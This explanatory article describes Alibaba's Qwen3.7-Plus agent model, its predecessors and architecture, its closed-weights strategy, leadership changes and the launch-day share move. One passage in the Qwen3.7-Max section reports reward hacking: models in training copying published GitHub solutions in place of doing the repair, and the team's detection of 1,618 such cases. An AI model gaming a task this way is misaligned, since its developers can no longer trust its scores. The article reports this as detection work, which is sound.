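# Qwen3.7-Plus: Alibaba's Multimodal Agent Model of June 2026

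## What Qwen3.7-Plus is

Qwen3.7-Plus is an AI model that the Qwen team at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, released on 2 June 2026. It takes text, images and video and answers in text. It can describe a photograph or answer questions about a film clip, but Alibaba built it mainly for longer tasks that combine reading a phone or computer screen and choosing where to tap, issuing typed commands, and writing and testing software. Alibaba Cloud announced it as a "multimodal interactive hybrid agent". "Multimodal" means that it handles more than one kind of data, and "hybrid" refers to the mix of taps and typed commands.

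The model is proprietary. Customers use it over the internet and cannot download it, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It is no longer Alibaba's newest model. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported the launch of a successor to the company's top model on 16 November. Alibaba Cloud's customer guide, *Text Generation and Visual Understanding*, already lists a preview of Qwen4-Max but still recommends Qwen3.7-Plus to customers who want a balance of capability and cost.

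### Alibaba, Alibaba Cloud and the Qwen team

Alibaba Group is based in Hangzhou and runs the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. Its cloud computing arm, Alibaba Cloud, rents out computing power, storage and AI models. AI-related products brought in 30% of Alibaba Cloud's external revenue in the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, according to DIGITIMES's *Alibaba puts CEO directly in charge of new unit*.

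"Qwen" primarily refers to a family of models, whose Chinese name is Tongyi Qianwen. It can also refer to the researchers, as Qwen's *Key Concepts* attributes the family to the "Qwen Team, Alibaba Group". Since March 2026, there has also been a separate Qwen business unit.

That unit dates from a reorganisation in which Alibaba gathered its AI work into a group called Alibaba Token Hub, on a level with its e-commerce and cloud businesses. According to a staff letter from the chief executive, Eddie Wu, reported in *China's Alibaba Sets Up New Token Group to Revamp AI Business* (Chen Yangyuan, 2026), Tongyi Lab develops the models, a "model as a service" line provides them to business customers, and the Qwen unit and two others build applications on top of them. The Qwen unit's application is a personal AI assistant, according to PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent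 Economy*. The researchers who train the Qwen models work on the Tongyi side. Much of the press coverage blurs this distinction. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, for example, credited the launch of Qwen3.7-Plus to Alibaba's "subsidiary, Qwen".

Tongyi Lab changed status twice in the months around the release. On 8 April, Wu upgraded it to the "Tongyi large model business unit" under Zhou Jingren, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026), and it formally remained one on 2 June. Six days after the release, Alibaba merged it with Future Life Lab, a group from the shopping business that had been making video generators. Wency Chen (2026), in *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape*, reported that Wu would run the merged division, Token Foundry, himself. She still used the name "Tongyi Lab" two months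 after the unit was renamed. Token Foundry sits inside Alibaba Token Hub, next to the Qwen business unit, according to DoNews' *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026).

Customers use Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's service for accessing models, rather than dealing with any of these groups directly. The service is called Bailian in China. Alibaba has begun replacing both names, with QwenCloud abroad and Qianwen AI Platform in mainland China, according to *QwenCloud and Qianwen AI Platform (Qwen models)*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many model providers. Alibaba Cloud's help pages for Qwen3.7-Plus still use "Model Studio".

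### How Qwen names work

In "Qwen3.7-Plus", 3.7 is the generation and Plus is one of three main tiers. As of April 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* described Max as the most capable tier and the best for complex tasks, Plus as a balance of performance, speed and cost, and Flash as the fast, cheap choice for simple tasks.

Alibaba does not release every tier for each version number, so the models on sale at any moment come from different generations and can't be compared reliably by number alone. The April list included Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.5-Flash, and Alibaba Cloud rated the newer Plus model as comparable to the older Max on text. The later customer guide recommends a Max model from generation 4, a Plus from 3.7 and a Flash from 3.8.

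A higher tier does not always have every ability of a lower one. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.7-max* describes that model as the largest and most capable of its series, yet the model accepted only text. In generation 3.7, the mid-priced Qwen3.7-Plus was the model that accepted visual input.

The names of models that Alibaba offers for download usually include a size instead of a tier such as Plus or Max. For example, the recent Qwen4-35B-A3B, covered in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), has about 35 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It uses about 3 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, a design called a mixture of experts. Tier names don't indicate size. Stan put the closed Qwen4-Max at 2.4 trillion parameters, but Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.7-plus*, the official specification of Qwen3.7-Plus,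 gives no count.

A longer name, qwen3.7-plus-2026-05-26, identifies a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model. Alibaba Cloud can switch the short name to a newer snapshot, so test results from different months may come from different versions. It typically withdraws an old snapshot a month after the next one appears. Alibaba Cloud's specification lists only the May snapshot and lists the two names as equivalent.

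### Changing a setting on a phone

Suppose someone asks Qwen3.7-Plus to open the Settings app on a phone and make the text larger. This task involves most of the terms needed to understand the model.

The model only receives data and returns text, so a separate program, the **agent framework**, operates the phone. The framework takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request and a list of permitted actions. The model returns an action in a fixed format, such as a tap at the coordinates of the "Display" entry. The framework performs the tap and sends a new screenshot. This repeats until the model returns a message that the text is larger or the framework reaches its step limit. A model that acts over many steps and reads the results is an **agent**.

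According to The Standard, Alibaba promised that Qwen3.7-Plus would perform stably across three agent frameworks: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenClaw and Alibaba's own Qwen Code. This matters because a framework can make a good model perform badly, for instance by shrinking a screenshot until its labels are unreadable.

The framework reaches the model through an **API** (application programming interface), a documented format for sending requests from one program to another. Connecting through Model Studio takes a few lines of code containing an access key, a web address and the model's name. The service accepts requests in the format used by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Alibaba Cloud says developers can move existing programs over by changing only those three items. According to The Decoder, Qwen3.7-Plus also supports Anthropic's format, so it works directly with Claude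 Code.

The API measures all input and output in **tokens**. A text token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and the service converts screenshots into tokens too. Alibaba Cloud charges per million tokens, with a higher price for those the model writes than for those it reads. Agents use many tokens because the framework usually resends the whole history at every step. If every step added a screenshot of 2,000 tokens, a 50-step task would end with 100,000 tokens of screenshots in its history, but the framework would have sent about 2.5 million in total. Alibaba Cloud's discounts for repeated input reduce the cost.

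The history also has to fit into the **context window**, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, which is 1,000,000 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Changing the text size would use far fewer tokens, but an agent that works for hours on a piece of software might approach the limit. Its framework then has to drop or summarise the earlier steps.

So far the agent has used the phone's **GUI**, or graphical user interface, which is the buttons, menus and fields that a person sees. When an Android phone is connected to a computer, the agent can also type commands through a **CLI**, or command-line interface. A single command can set the text size without opening any app. The command is faster and makes clear what it changed, but it exists only where a programmer has provided one. The screen works for nearly anything that a person can do, but it takes many steps, each of which fails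 if the tap lands in the wrong place. A hybrid agent chooses between the two as it goes. It might set the text size by command, then open the Settings app to see whether the change took effect. Alibaba has combined them elsewhere too, and *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a separate model that mixes screen operations with commands and can issue several actions in one reply.

In **thinking mode**, the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Here it might write that text size could be under "Display" or "Accessibility", and that it will try "Display" first. The reasoning uses time and tokens, which is wasteful for an obvious tap but may be worth it on an unfamiliar screen. Alibaba Cloud caps the reasoning at 262,144 tokens, about a quarter of the context window.

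Finally, the phone's owner may not want to send screenshots to Alibaba Cloud's computers. This is avoidable with a model that has **open weights**, because the developer publishes its parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run it privately. The hardware requirements can be high. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, gave the download size of one open Qwen model from February as 807 gigabytes. Alibaba released a proprietary model alongside that one, and has long published some Qwen models while selling access to others. It sells access to Qwen3.7-Plus without publishing the parameters, so the screenshots have to go to Alibaba Cloud. For the same reason, outside researchers can study only the model's outputs.

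### Understanding images and making them

Qwen3.7-Plus is multimodal in the sense that it accepts images, not that it generates them. Its specification lists text, images and video as inputs and text as the only output. It doesn't list audio as either, although Alibaba described "full-modality input" in its announcement.

Alibaba has other models for generating images and videos. The Qianwen AI Platform's catalogue lists Qwen-Image and Wan models under "Generation", a separate heading from "Understanding". Happy Horse, which came to Token Foundry with Future Life Lab, is another video generator.

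The line is easy to miss in practice because text can have visual results. Given a screenshot of a web page, Qwen3.7-Plus can write code that draws a similar page in a browser. An agent can also call a second model. The week Qwen3.7-Plus launched, Alibaba Cloud publicised a command-line tool that gives agents access to more than 150 models, including image and video generators. An agent running on Qwen3.7-Plus could use the tool to generate an illustration and place it on the page. The user would see one system at work, even though a different model made the picture.

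### Benchmarks and who runs them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The text-size job could be one such task. The phone would start in a known state, the model would receive the instruction, and a test script would then check whether the stored value had changed. AndroidWorld, one of the benchmarks the Qwen team published results for, consists of tasks in Android apps. A model's score is the share of tasks it completes.

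A benchmark score depends on the model, the framework, the number of steps allowed, the amount of thinking, and whether a failed task gets a second try. An agent that needs 30 steps to find the right menu fails under a limit of 20 and passes under a limit of 50. A developer testing its own model chooses these settings knowing the model's habits, and decides afterwards which benchmarks to publish and which rivals to include. It may also have trained the model on similar tasks. Even if every figure is accurate, a developer's score is best read as what the model achieved under conditions that suited it.

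An outside tester has less reason to favour any one model and can put all of them through the same procedure, so its results are better suited to comparing models from different companies. Artificial Analysis' *Alibaba Cloud* compares 28 models that Alibaba Cloud serves by price, time per task and a composite score, the Intelligence Index. However, a composite score may barely test what a particular buyer needs, such as operating a phone, and a standard set-up can suit one model badly. An outsider also cannot easily tell whether the test questions were in a model's training data.

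The two kinds of evidence diverged for an earlier Qwen model, Qwen3-Max. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* reported that it beat large models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI in Alibaba's tests but finished just behind a smaller Qwen model on the Intelligence Index. Both results may well be right, since the tests differed. But a customer who had read only Alibaba's figures would probably not have guessed that a smaller model from the same company might do as well.

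Some figures combine outside results with Alibaba's own selection and wording. Alibaba announced that Qwen3.7-Plus ranked fifth in the world on Vision Arena, the part of the public site Arena where users vote between two anonymous answers about images. The wording matters because fifth place among companies would mean something different from fifth place among models. The votes also measure preference, so users may choose a wrong answer because it is pleasant to read.

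## February to May 2026: the Qwen models that led to it

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on 16 February 2026, Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April and Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May. Qwen3.5 is the most useful for understanding Qwen3.7-Plus because it was the last generation in which Alibaba published the Plus model's weights and described its design in detail.

### How Qwen3.5 works

The Qwen team mixed images and text early in Qwen3.5's training, according to Alibaba Cloud's launch post. A common alternative is to train a model on text first and attach an image component later. With early mixing, an encoder converts patches of an image into vectors, lists of numbers like those that represent text tokens inside the model. These vectors join the text in one sequence, and the model learns from both at once. The same parameters can then learn about menus from written instructions and from pictures of menus.

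Alibaba reported that Qwen3.5 outperformed Qwen3-VL, its earlier line of vision models. The margin was small on ScreenSpot Pro (65.6 against 62.0), which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screenshot. It was much larger on OSWorld-Verified (62.2 against 38.1), a set of multi-step tasks on a computer desktop. This suggests that much of the progress in operating computers came from better planning and recovery from mistakes rather than from better vision.

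The largest Qwen3.5 model is a mixture of experts with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. Each of its 60 layers contains 512 small networks called experts. A router scores them for each token, sends the token to the ten with the highest scores and combines their outputs. One further expert processes every token. If each expert has the usual three weight matrices, the dimensions on Qwen's model card imply that the experts hold about 387 billion parameters, of which only about 8 billion are used for each token. The other 9 billion active parameters are in parts that every token passes through, such as attention. This design reduces computation, but all the experts must still be stored because the next token may be sent to different ones.

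Attention is the part of a model that lets one token draw on earlier ones. In standard attention, the model computes and stores a key and a value for every token, roughly a label and the content filed under it. For each new token, the model also computes a query, compares it with every stored key, and returns a blend of the values whose keys match best. The store and the work of searching it both grow with each token, so an agent with dozens of screenshots in its history needs a lot of memory and computation.

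Three quarters of Qwen3.5's layers instead use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention from the paper *Gated Delta Networks* (2024). Each of these layers replaces the growing store with a fixed-size matrix, or grid of numbers. Simpler kinds of linear attention add every new key and value to the matrix, so values with similar keys get mixed together. For example, if a text gives a meeting room as 4 and later corrects it to 9, a simplified memory that holds room numbers directly would add the two and store 13.

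The delta rule corrects the entry. The layer looks up what the matrix returns for the key, which is 4, subtracts this from the new value to get 5, and writes only the difference. The next lookup returns 9. The "gate" adds forgetting: before each write, the layer multiplies the whole matrix by a number α between 0 and 1, which fades the older content. Another number, β, sets how far the write moves the stored value towards the new one. The model computes both numbers from the current token, so it can learn when to forget. For a matrix S, a key k and a value v, the full update is:

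S_new = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

In the room example, α and β are both 1 and the key has length 1.

A matrix of fixed size can't hold everything, and *Gated Delta Networks* noted that this makes particular details hard to retrieve. Qwen3.5 therefore has one layer of full attention after every three Gated DeltaNet layers. Based on the dimensions on the model card, a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about a million numbers however long the text is. A full-attention layer stores 1,024 numbers per token, so it stores more than a Gated DeltaNet layer after about a thousand tokens, and 256 times as much at the model's native limit of 262,144 tokens. Only 15 of the 60 layers use full attention, which saves memory on long texts.

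Experiments with alternatives support the three-to-one ratio. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), equal numbers of linear and full-attention layers wasted memory, while seven linear layers for every full-attention layer made the model worse at recalling details. The Qwen team later found that a three-to-one hybrid outperformed a model with only full-attention layers on eight of nine benchmarks. The team cautioned in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that the results don't show which component caused each improvement.

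Alibaba reported that Qwen3.5 had 8.6 times the output rate of Qwen3-Max with 32,000 tokens in context, and 19 times with 256,000. This design should produce a lead that grows with context length. However, Qwen3-Max is a much larger model, with over a trillion parameters. Compared with the smaller Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3.5 had 3.5 times the output rate at 32,000 tokens and 7.2 times at 256,000.

The last major change was in reinforcement learning, which followed the initial training on text and images. The model attempts a task in a simulated environment, such as a computer terminal, and a program scores the result. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. A model that practises in only a few environments may learn tricks that don't work elsewhere, so the Qwen team used many more environments and made them much harder. The team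 credited this expansion with most of the improvement over Qwen3 at this stage of training. It supported this claim with a chart of the model's average rank on five agent benchmarks and promised further results in a technical report.

Agent tasks also vary in length, and a long attempt can leave much of the hardware idle. The team separated the machines that generate attempts from those that update the parameters, so neither group had to wait for the other. As a result, some attempts come from an outdated version of the model, and the training system has to limit how outdated that version can be. Alibaba reported an overall speedup of three to five times.

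### Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus

Qwen3.5-Plus was the hosted version of the open 397-billion-parameter model. Alibaba Cloud added a default context window of a million tokens and built-in tools, such as web search, that the model could choose to use. Customers could also download the underlying model. Its weights were released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, according to *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*. Customers could extend the downloaded model's context window to about a million tokens themselves, although Qwen warned that the method might make the model worse on short texts.

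Customers no longer had that choice with Qwen3.6-Plus, which Alibaba sold through its API without releasing the weights. The Qwen team promised in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus* to open "smaller-scale variants" within days, and it released models with 35 billion and 27 billion parameters later that month.

The main improvement was in coding. Alibaba said the model could break down a request for a change to a large software project, write the code, test it and revise it. It scored 61.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of tasks in a command-line terminal, up from 52.5 for Qwen3.5. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes bugs in real software projects, it scored 78.8, up from 76.4.

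Alibaba emphasised practical uses of the model's vision. According to Alibaba Cloud (2026), Qwen3.6-Plus could turn a screenshot, a hand-drawn page layout or a product prototype into working code for a web page, and was better at handling dense documents and long videos. The published vision scores rose much less than the coding scores. CometAPI, which resells access to models, listed Alibaba's results as 91.2 for reading documents (OmniDocBench), 85.4 for questions about everyday photographs (RealWorldQA) and 87.8 for video with subtitles (VideoMME). Qwen3.5 had scored 90.8, 83.9 and 87.5.

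Qwen3.6-Plus also introduced preserve_thinking, a setting that keeps the model's earlier reasoning available during a long task. By April, a Plus model could read a screen, write code and act through an agent framework. Alibaba called this combination a "capability loop" two months before it launched Qwen3.7-Plus as a hybrid agent.

### Qwen3.7-Max and the 35-hour run

Qwen3.7-Max accepted only text input, and Alibaba designed it for tasks that take hundreds or thousands of steps. The model's launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, contains most of what Alibaba has said about agent training in generation 3.7.

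The Qwen team divided each training exercise into a task, such as repairing a program; a harness, which is the agent framework; and a verifier, which is the program that decides whether the task was completed. Because the parts are interchangeable, 100 tasks, five harnesses and two verifiers could yield up to 1,000 exercises. More importantly, the model trains on the same task under different conditions, so a habit that works in only one framework, such as relying on the exact name of a tool, fails in the others.

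Alibaba reported consistent results across frameworks on its own benchmarks, QwenClawBench and CoWorkBench. It also said the environments in its evaluation had never appeared in training. That would make the results better evidence of general skill, but outsiders can't check the claim.

Reinforcement learning can also reward cheating. A model that has to repair a program might copy the published solution from GitHub, a site where developers share code. The Qwen team used Qwen3.7-Max to search records of training attempts for such cases. It wrote 13 new detection rules and flagged 1,618 cases over more than 80 hours. Alibaba called the flags accurate but did not give an error rate.

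In the best-known demonstration, the model tried to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a chip. This kernel computes attention between new tokens and up to 32,000 stored ones. The model worked on a Zhenwu M890, a processor from Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head that was not part of its training. It received a task description, the existing code and a script to evaluate new versions, but no hardware documentation or example kernels for that chip.

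The model wrote a version, compiled it, read the errors or timings and tried again for about 35 hours, making 1,158 tool calls and evaluating 432 kernels. The best result was 10.0 times as fast as the starting code, as a geometric mean (an average suited to ratios) over several workloads. According to Alibaba, the model was still finding improvements after 30 hours.

Alibaba's accounts differ on what the kernel was ten times faster than. In a press release, Alibaba (2026) compared it with the chip manufacturer's official version. In the more detailed launch post, the comparison is with the standard version, written in a language called Triton, from SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The launch post is probably more reliable. Code that nobody had tuned for this chip would also have left a lot of room for improvement, so the tenfold figure doesn't mean that the model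 beat T-Head's engineers by that much.

Alibaba gave the same job to other models. GLM-5.1 achieved a 7.3x speedup, Kimi K2.6 5.0x, DeepSeek V4 Pro 3.3x and Qwen3.6-Plus 1.1x. A session ended early if the model made no tool calls for five consecutive rounds, so the results depended on persistence as well as skill. Alibaba did not report repeated runs, so it is unclear how much luck affected the results. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted that no independent benchmark had yet confirmed that Qwen3.7-Max could do long agentic tasks.

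Qwen3.7-Max had a more ordinary result on KernelBench L3, a set of 50 kernel problems on an NVIDIA chip. Its median speedup over plain code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, was 1.98. It beat PyTorch's automatic optimiser on 96% of the problems, compared with 98% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 48% for Qwen3.6-Plus. The gap between the two Qwen models is large here too, so the 35-hour run is less likely to have been a fluke.

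Alibaba's published scores rise steadily across the three generations, with the largest gains in terminal work. Together AI's *Qwen3.6-Plus* repeats the figures in the middle column.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-Plus | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 69.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.4 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 88.4 | 90.4 | 92.4 |
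| MMMU (exam questions with images) | 85.0 | 86.0 | Text only |

The Terminal-Bench figures aren't strictly comparable because Alibaba gave Qwen3.6-Plus three hours per task and Qwen3.7-Max five, though on a less powerful machine. The last column is also for a higher-tier model. In outside testing, Qwen3.7-Max scored 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, just below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 57.2. It used about 97 million output tokens on the tests, compared with an average of 35 million.

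### Was a closed Qwen3.7-Plus a big departure?

*Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus supports text, video and imagery inputs at low cost* (2026), an article on the technology news site VentureBeat, called the model's closed release "a big departure from the Qwen strategy to date", which it described as mainly releasing powerful open models. But Alibaba's main language models since the start of 2025 have been a mix of open and closed releases.

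| Release | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235 billion parameters | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| February and March 2026 | Qwen3.5, eight sizes up to 397 billion parameters | Open |
| 2 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| 16 and 22 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B | Open |
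| 20 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| 2 June 2026 | Qwen3.7-Plus | Closed |

Fortune (2025) reported that Alibaba described all Qwen3 models as open source when it launched the family in April 2025. That stopped being true in September, when Alibaba added the closed Qwen3-Max. It did not open any Max-class model until Qwen3.8 in August 2026, according to Qwen's release log. Keeping Qwen3.7-Max closed was therefore normal for its tier, although VentureBeat had presented its release as a pivot too.

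The Plus tier became closed in April. Customers could download the model behind Qwen3.5-Plus but not Qwen3.6-Plus. Qwen3.7-Plus, in June, was the second closed Plus model in a row, so the "big departure" VentureBeat described had happened about two months earlier.

VentureBeat was nevertheless right that open-model users had lost a lot. The largest open model fell from 397 billion parameters in Qwen3.5 to 35 billion in Qwen3.6. The release log has no entry for Qwen3.7, so users who wanted open weights in June had to stay with an older generation. The loss was somewhat smaller than the parameter counts suggest, since the Qwen team advertised the 27-billion-parameter model as having "flagship-level coding", but Alibaba no longer released the weights of its strongest models.

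Alibaba most likely kept the weights closed to make money. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* linked the closed weights to Alibaba's decision to start charging for Qwen Code, and inferred that the company now put revenue ahead of reach. Alibaba's targets fit this reading. In May, Eddie Wu expected annual recurring revenue from the company's model and application platform to pass 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in the June quarter and reach 30 billion by the end of the year. Customers who run a downloaded model on their own computers add nothing to that revenue.

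### The resignation of Junyang Lin

Some observers connected the closed releases to a change of leadership. Junyang Lin, the Qwen team's technical lead, submitted his resignation on 3 March, according to TechNode, and announced it on X early the next morning. Yu Bowen, who led post-training (the stage that includes reinforcement learning), left around the same time. Wu accepted Lin's resignation on 5 March. In a memo that day, he put Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, temporarily in charge of Tongyi Lab and promised to continue the open-source strategy, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). Zhou Hao, a former Google DeepMind researcher, took over post-training.

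The best-documented background to the resignation is Tongyi Lab's plan to reorganise Lin's team. The team handled every stage of making a model, and the lab planned to divide it into separate units for pretraining, post-training, text, images and other functions. Under the plan, Lin would manage less of the work. He had argued for integrating these functions more closely, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*, which translates reports from the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr. At an emergency staff meeting on 4 March, executives described the changes as an expansion and admitted that they had communicated them badly.

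At the same meeting, staff asked why outside customers could buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while the Qwen team went short, and Zhou Jingren acknowledged that resources were tight. The core team had just over 100 people, compared with nearly 2,000 in ByteDance's equivalent group, according to Cheng in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. A source close to the team gave Lu (2026) another explanation in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, saying that Alibaba had set Lin's group to compete with one under the AI researcher Steven Hoi. These accounts can all be partly true, and Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* stated that no single reason had been confirmed.

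There is evidence of a dispute about strategy, but no evidence that it drove Lin out. LatePost reported that people inside Alibaba had questioned whether free models were reducing the company's API sales, and that some executives considered Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product". CnTechPost also described Alibaba as weighing open models against revenue. Jia Yangqing, a former Alibaba executive quoted by Recode China AI, suggested that friction between these aims was likely, but called the idea "pure speculation".

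By May, VentureBeat was describing the closed Qwen3.7-Max as the outcome that many analysts had feared when Lin and his colleagues left. Their departure may not explain why Alibaba kept its newer models closed. Qwen3.6-Plus came out four weeks after Lin resigned, but Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while he led the team. It's also unclear how much of the open-source policy was his. The Decoder credited him with shaping it, whereas the machine-written summary of Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) attributes it to Zhou Jingren, who stayed. None of these reports gives a date for the decision to close the Plus tier, and Alibaba may have made it before Lin resigned.

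## May to June 2026: preview, release and share price

Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Plus on Tuesday, 2 June 2026, nearly three weeks after a preview appeared on Arena. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares closed 6.6% higher that day, and some news reports attributed the rise to the model. The launch may have helped, but Chinese technology shares rose generally that day, and two of Alibaba's largest competitors gained more than it did.

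### From the preview to the release

According to the consultancy Digital Applied's *Qwen 3.7 Plus* (2026), Qwen3.7-Plus-Preview appeared on Arena around 14 May. Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Max six days later. A preview lets a developer collect users' votes before the model goes on sale, and gives it a ranking to quote at the launch. Digital Applied described this sequence as increasingly standard among Chinese AI companies.

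Alibaba Cloud dates the snapshot that customers use to 26 May, 12 days after the preview. That date identifies the version, not the start of sales. The Qwen team may have kept training the model between the two dates. If so, people who voted for the preview were judging a slightly different model from the one on sale, and the fifth place on Vision Arena that Alibaba advertised might not apply to the model customers use.

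Qwen announced the model publicly a week after the snapshot. The Standard reports that it did so on X on Tuesday, 2 June, and GMT8 Press' *Alibaba released the Qwen3.7-Plus multimodal intelligent body model* (2026) reports an announcement on Qwen's official account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. A report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, collected in PulseAugur's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.7-Plus multimodal agent model*, also dates the announcement to 2 June.

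### Why some pages give other dates

Time zones may explain why Digital Applied gives the date as 1 June. Beijing is 12 hours ahead of New York in summer, so anything Qwen posted before noon on Tuesday 2 June in Beijing came out on Monday 1 June in New York.

LLM Stats, a site that tracks AI models, gives the release date as 31 May, which is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of an earlier release. Time zones can't explain the date, because it was no longer 31 May anywhere when 2 June began in Beijing. The site lists the date as official but provides no evidence for it. It also labels the model's licence "non-commercial", although Alibaba sells the model to businesses.

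Digital Applied reported that Qwen's own launch post had another date, 21 May, and interpreted it as an internal date. That is plausible, because the snapshot described in Alibaba Cloud's specification didn't exist until 26 May. Qwen3.7-Max had launched on 20 May, so the team may have drafted the two posts together. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, gives the date as 3 June, which is probably when it added Qwen3.7-Plus to its list.

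The best single date for the release is 2 June, the date in China, where Alibaba is based. Chinese and Hong Kong reports both give that date.

### What Alibaba announced

Alibaba's main claim was that one model could see, reason and act as a hybrid agent. It said the upgrade improved more than image recognition. According to The Standard, it described a systematic improvement in the abilities an agent needs, from understanding and reasoning about complicated images to calling tools and finishing the job in code or on a screen. These abilities depend on one another, since an agent that reads a sales chart correctly still fails if it enters the figures in the wrong spreadsheet column.

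In its own, broader summary, Alibaba Cloud said the model could write code from a visual example, navigate a phone app from start to finish, and answer questions about an image using knowledge from the web. The company also claimed better understanding of video and driving scenes, which it called a foundation for autonomous driving and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots or other machines. These were future uses, since a car or robot would need other software to turn the model's text into movement.

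An automatic summary on PulseAugur said that the release of Qwen3.7-Plus marked Alibaba's expansion into embodied AI. The summary seems to have merged two stories, as at least one of its three source articles was about a different model, Qwen-VLA.

Alibaba Cloud called Qwen3.7-Plus Alibaba's most capable multimodal agent model so far, a claim that compares it only with the company's earlier models. According to The Decoder, the Qwen team said the model matched other companies' top-tier models on text but did not claim that it beat them across the board. Alibaba supported the announcement with benchmark tables and several demonstrations, including an app that the model had spent more than 11 hours building.

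Businesses and developers could use the model through Model Studio from the first day. Digital Applied listed access points in Beijing, Singapore and Virginia, and Alibaba Cloud's specification now also lists Frankfurt, Tokyo and Hong Kong. A nearby access point can shorten the delay on each request, and the time saved adds up when an agent makes hundreds of requests. Some other services added the model later.

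### Alibaba's shares on 2 June

The Standard reported during the day that Alibaba's shares had risen by as much as 6.84% after the announcement. They closed up 6.6% (The Standard, *Hang Seng Index rises above 26000*) at HK$130.90, according to the financial news site Parameter (2026). These figures imply that the shares had closed at about HK$122.80 on Monday and reached about HK$131.20 during the day, so they kept almost all of the gain until the close.

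The wider market also rose. The Hang Seng Index, which covers Hong Kong's largest listed companies, had its biggest daily gain in nearly two months, according to RTHK's *HK stocks surge on Tencent and Meituan gains* (2026). The Hang Seng Tech index, which covers technology companies, rose almost twice as much. The table combines closing figures from The Standard with two from Aliyah's *Hong Kong Stocks Rally on Tech Gains* (2026).

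| Share or index | Change on 2 June |
|---|---:|
| Tencent | +10.5% |
| Meituan | +9.3% |
| Alibaba | +6.6% |
| Lenovo | +5.9% |
| Kuaishou | +5.5% |
| Hang Seng Tech index | +4.7% |
| Hang Seng Index | +2.5% |

The Financial Times had reported that Tencent was close to launching an AI agent for WeChat's 1.4 billion Chinese users. Meituan, a food delivery company, had published its results on Monday, and there were signs that an expensive contest over one-hour delivery was easing, which was also relevant to Alibaba because it competes in that business. Aliyah also pointed to general optimism about AI and to record highs on Wall Street the night before. Neither RTHK nor *Tech shares rise in China, HK; investors evaluate Mideast peace talks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, mentioned Alibaba or Qwen when explaining the rally.

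An intraday high is a poor measure of how investors judged an announcement, because it is the day's highest price and reflects everything else that had moved the shares by then. In an earlier item in the news stream that carries Aliyah's report, the Hang Seng Index was up only 0.9% and Tencent 0.5%, so much of the rally came later in the session. The Standard gave no time for Alibaba's 6.84% gain, so the shares might have jumped as soon as investors read about the model, or climbed hours later along with Tencent.

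A better method is to compare the closing change with what the shares would probably have done without the announcement. Alibaba rose 6.6% and the Hang Seng Tech index rose 4.7%, a difference of 1.9 percentage points. Alibaba's lead over the other companies in the index was slightly larger, since its own rise helped lift the index. But some shares regularly move more than the market, and if Alibaba's usually moved 1.4 times as much as the index, the index's rise would account for the full 6.6%. Estimating the real ratio would take months of earlier prices, and even then a two-point difference could be ordinary daily variation.

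The size of the gain is another reason for doubt. Dividend figures in Alibaba Group's *Alibaba’s Cloud Revenue Growth Accelerates to 40% as AI Strategy Delivers* (2026) imply that the company has about 19 billion shares, so a rise of about HK$8.10 per share added roughly $20 billion to its market value. Alibaba expected annual recurring revenue from all its model and application services to reach only about $1.4 billion that quarter. It's hard to see how one mid-priced model could be worth $20 billion by itself, especially when a preview had been public since mid-May. But investors do pay for future growth, and they may have seen the launch as a good sign for the wider AI business.

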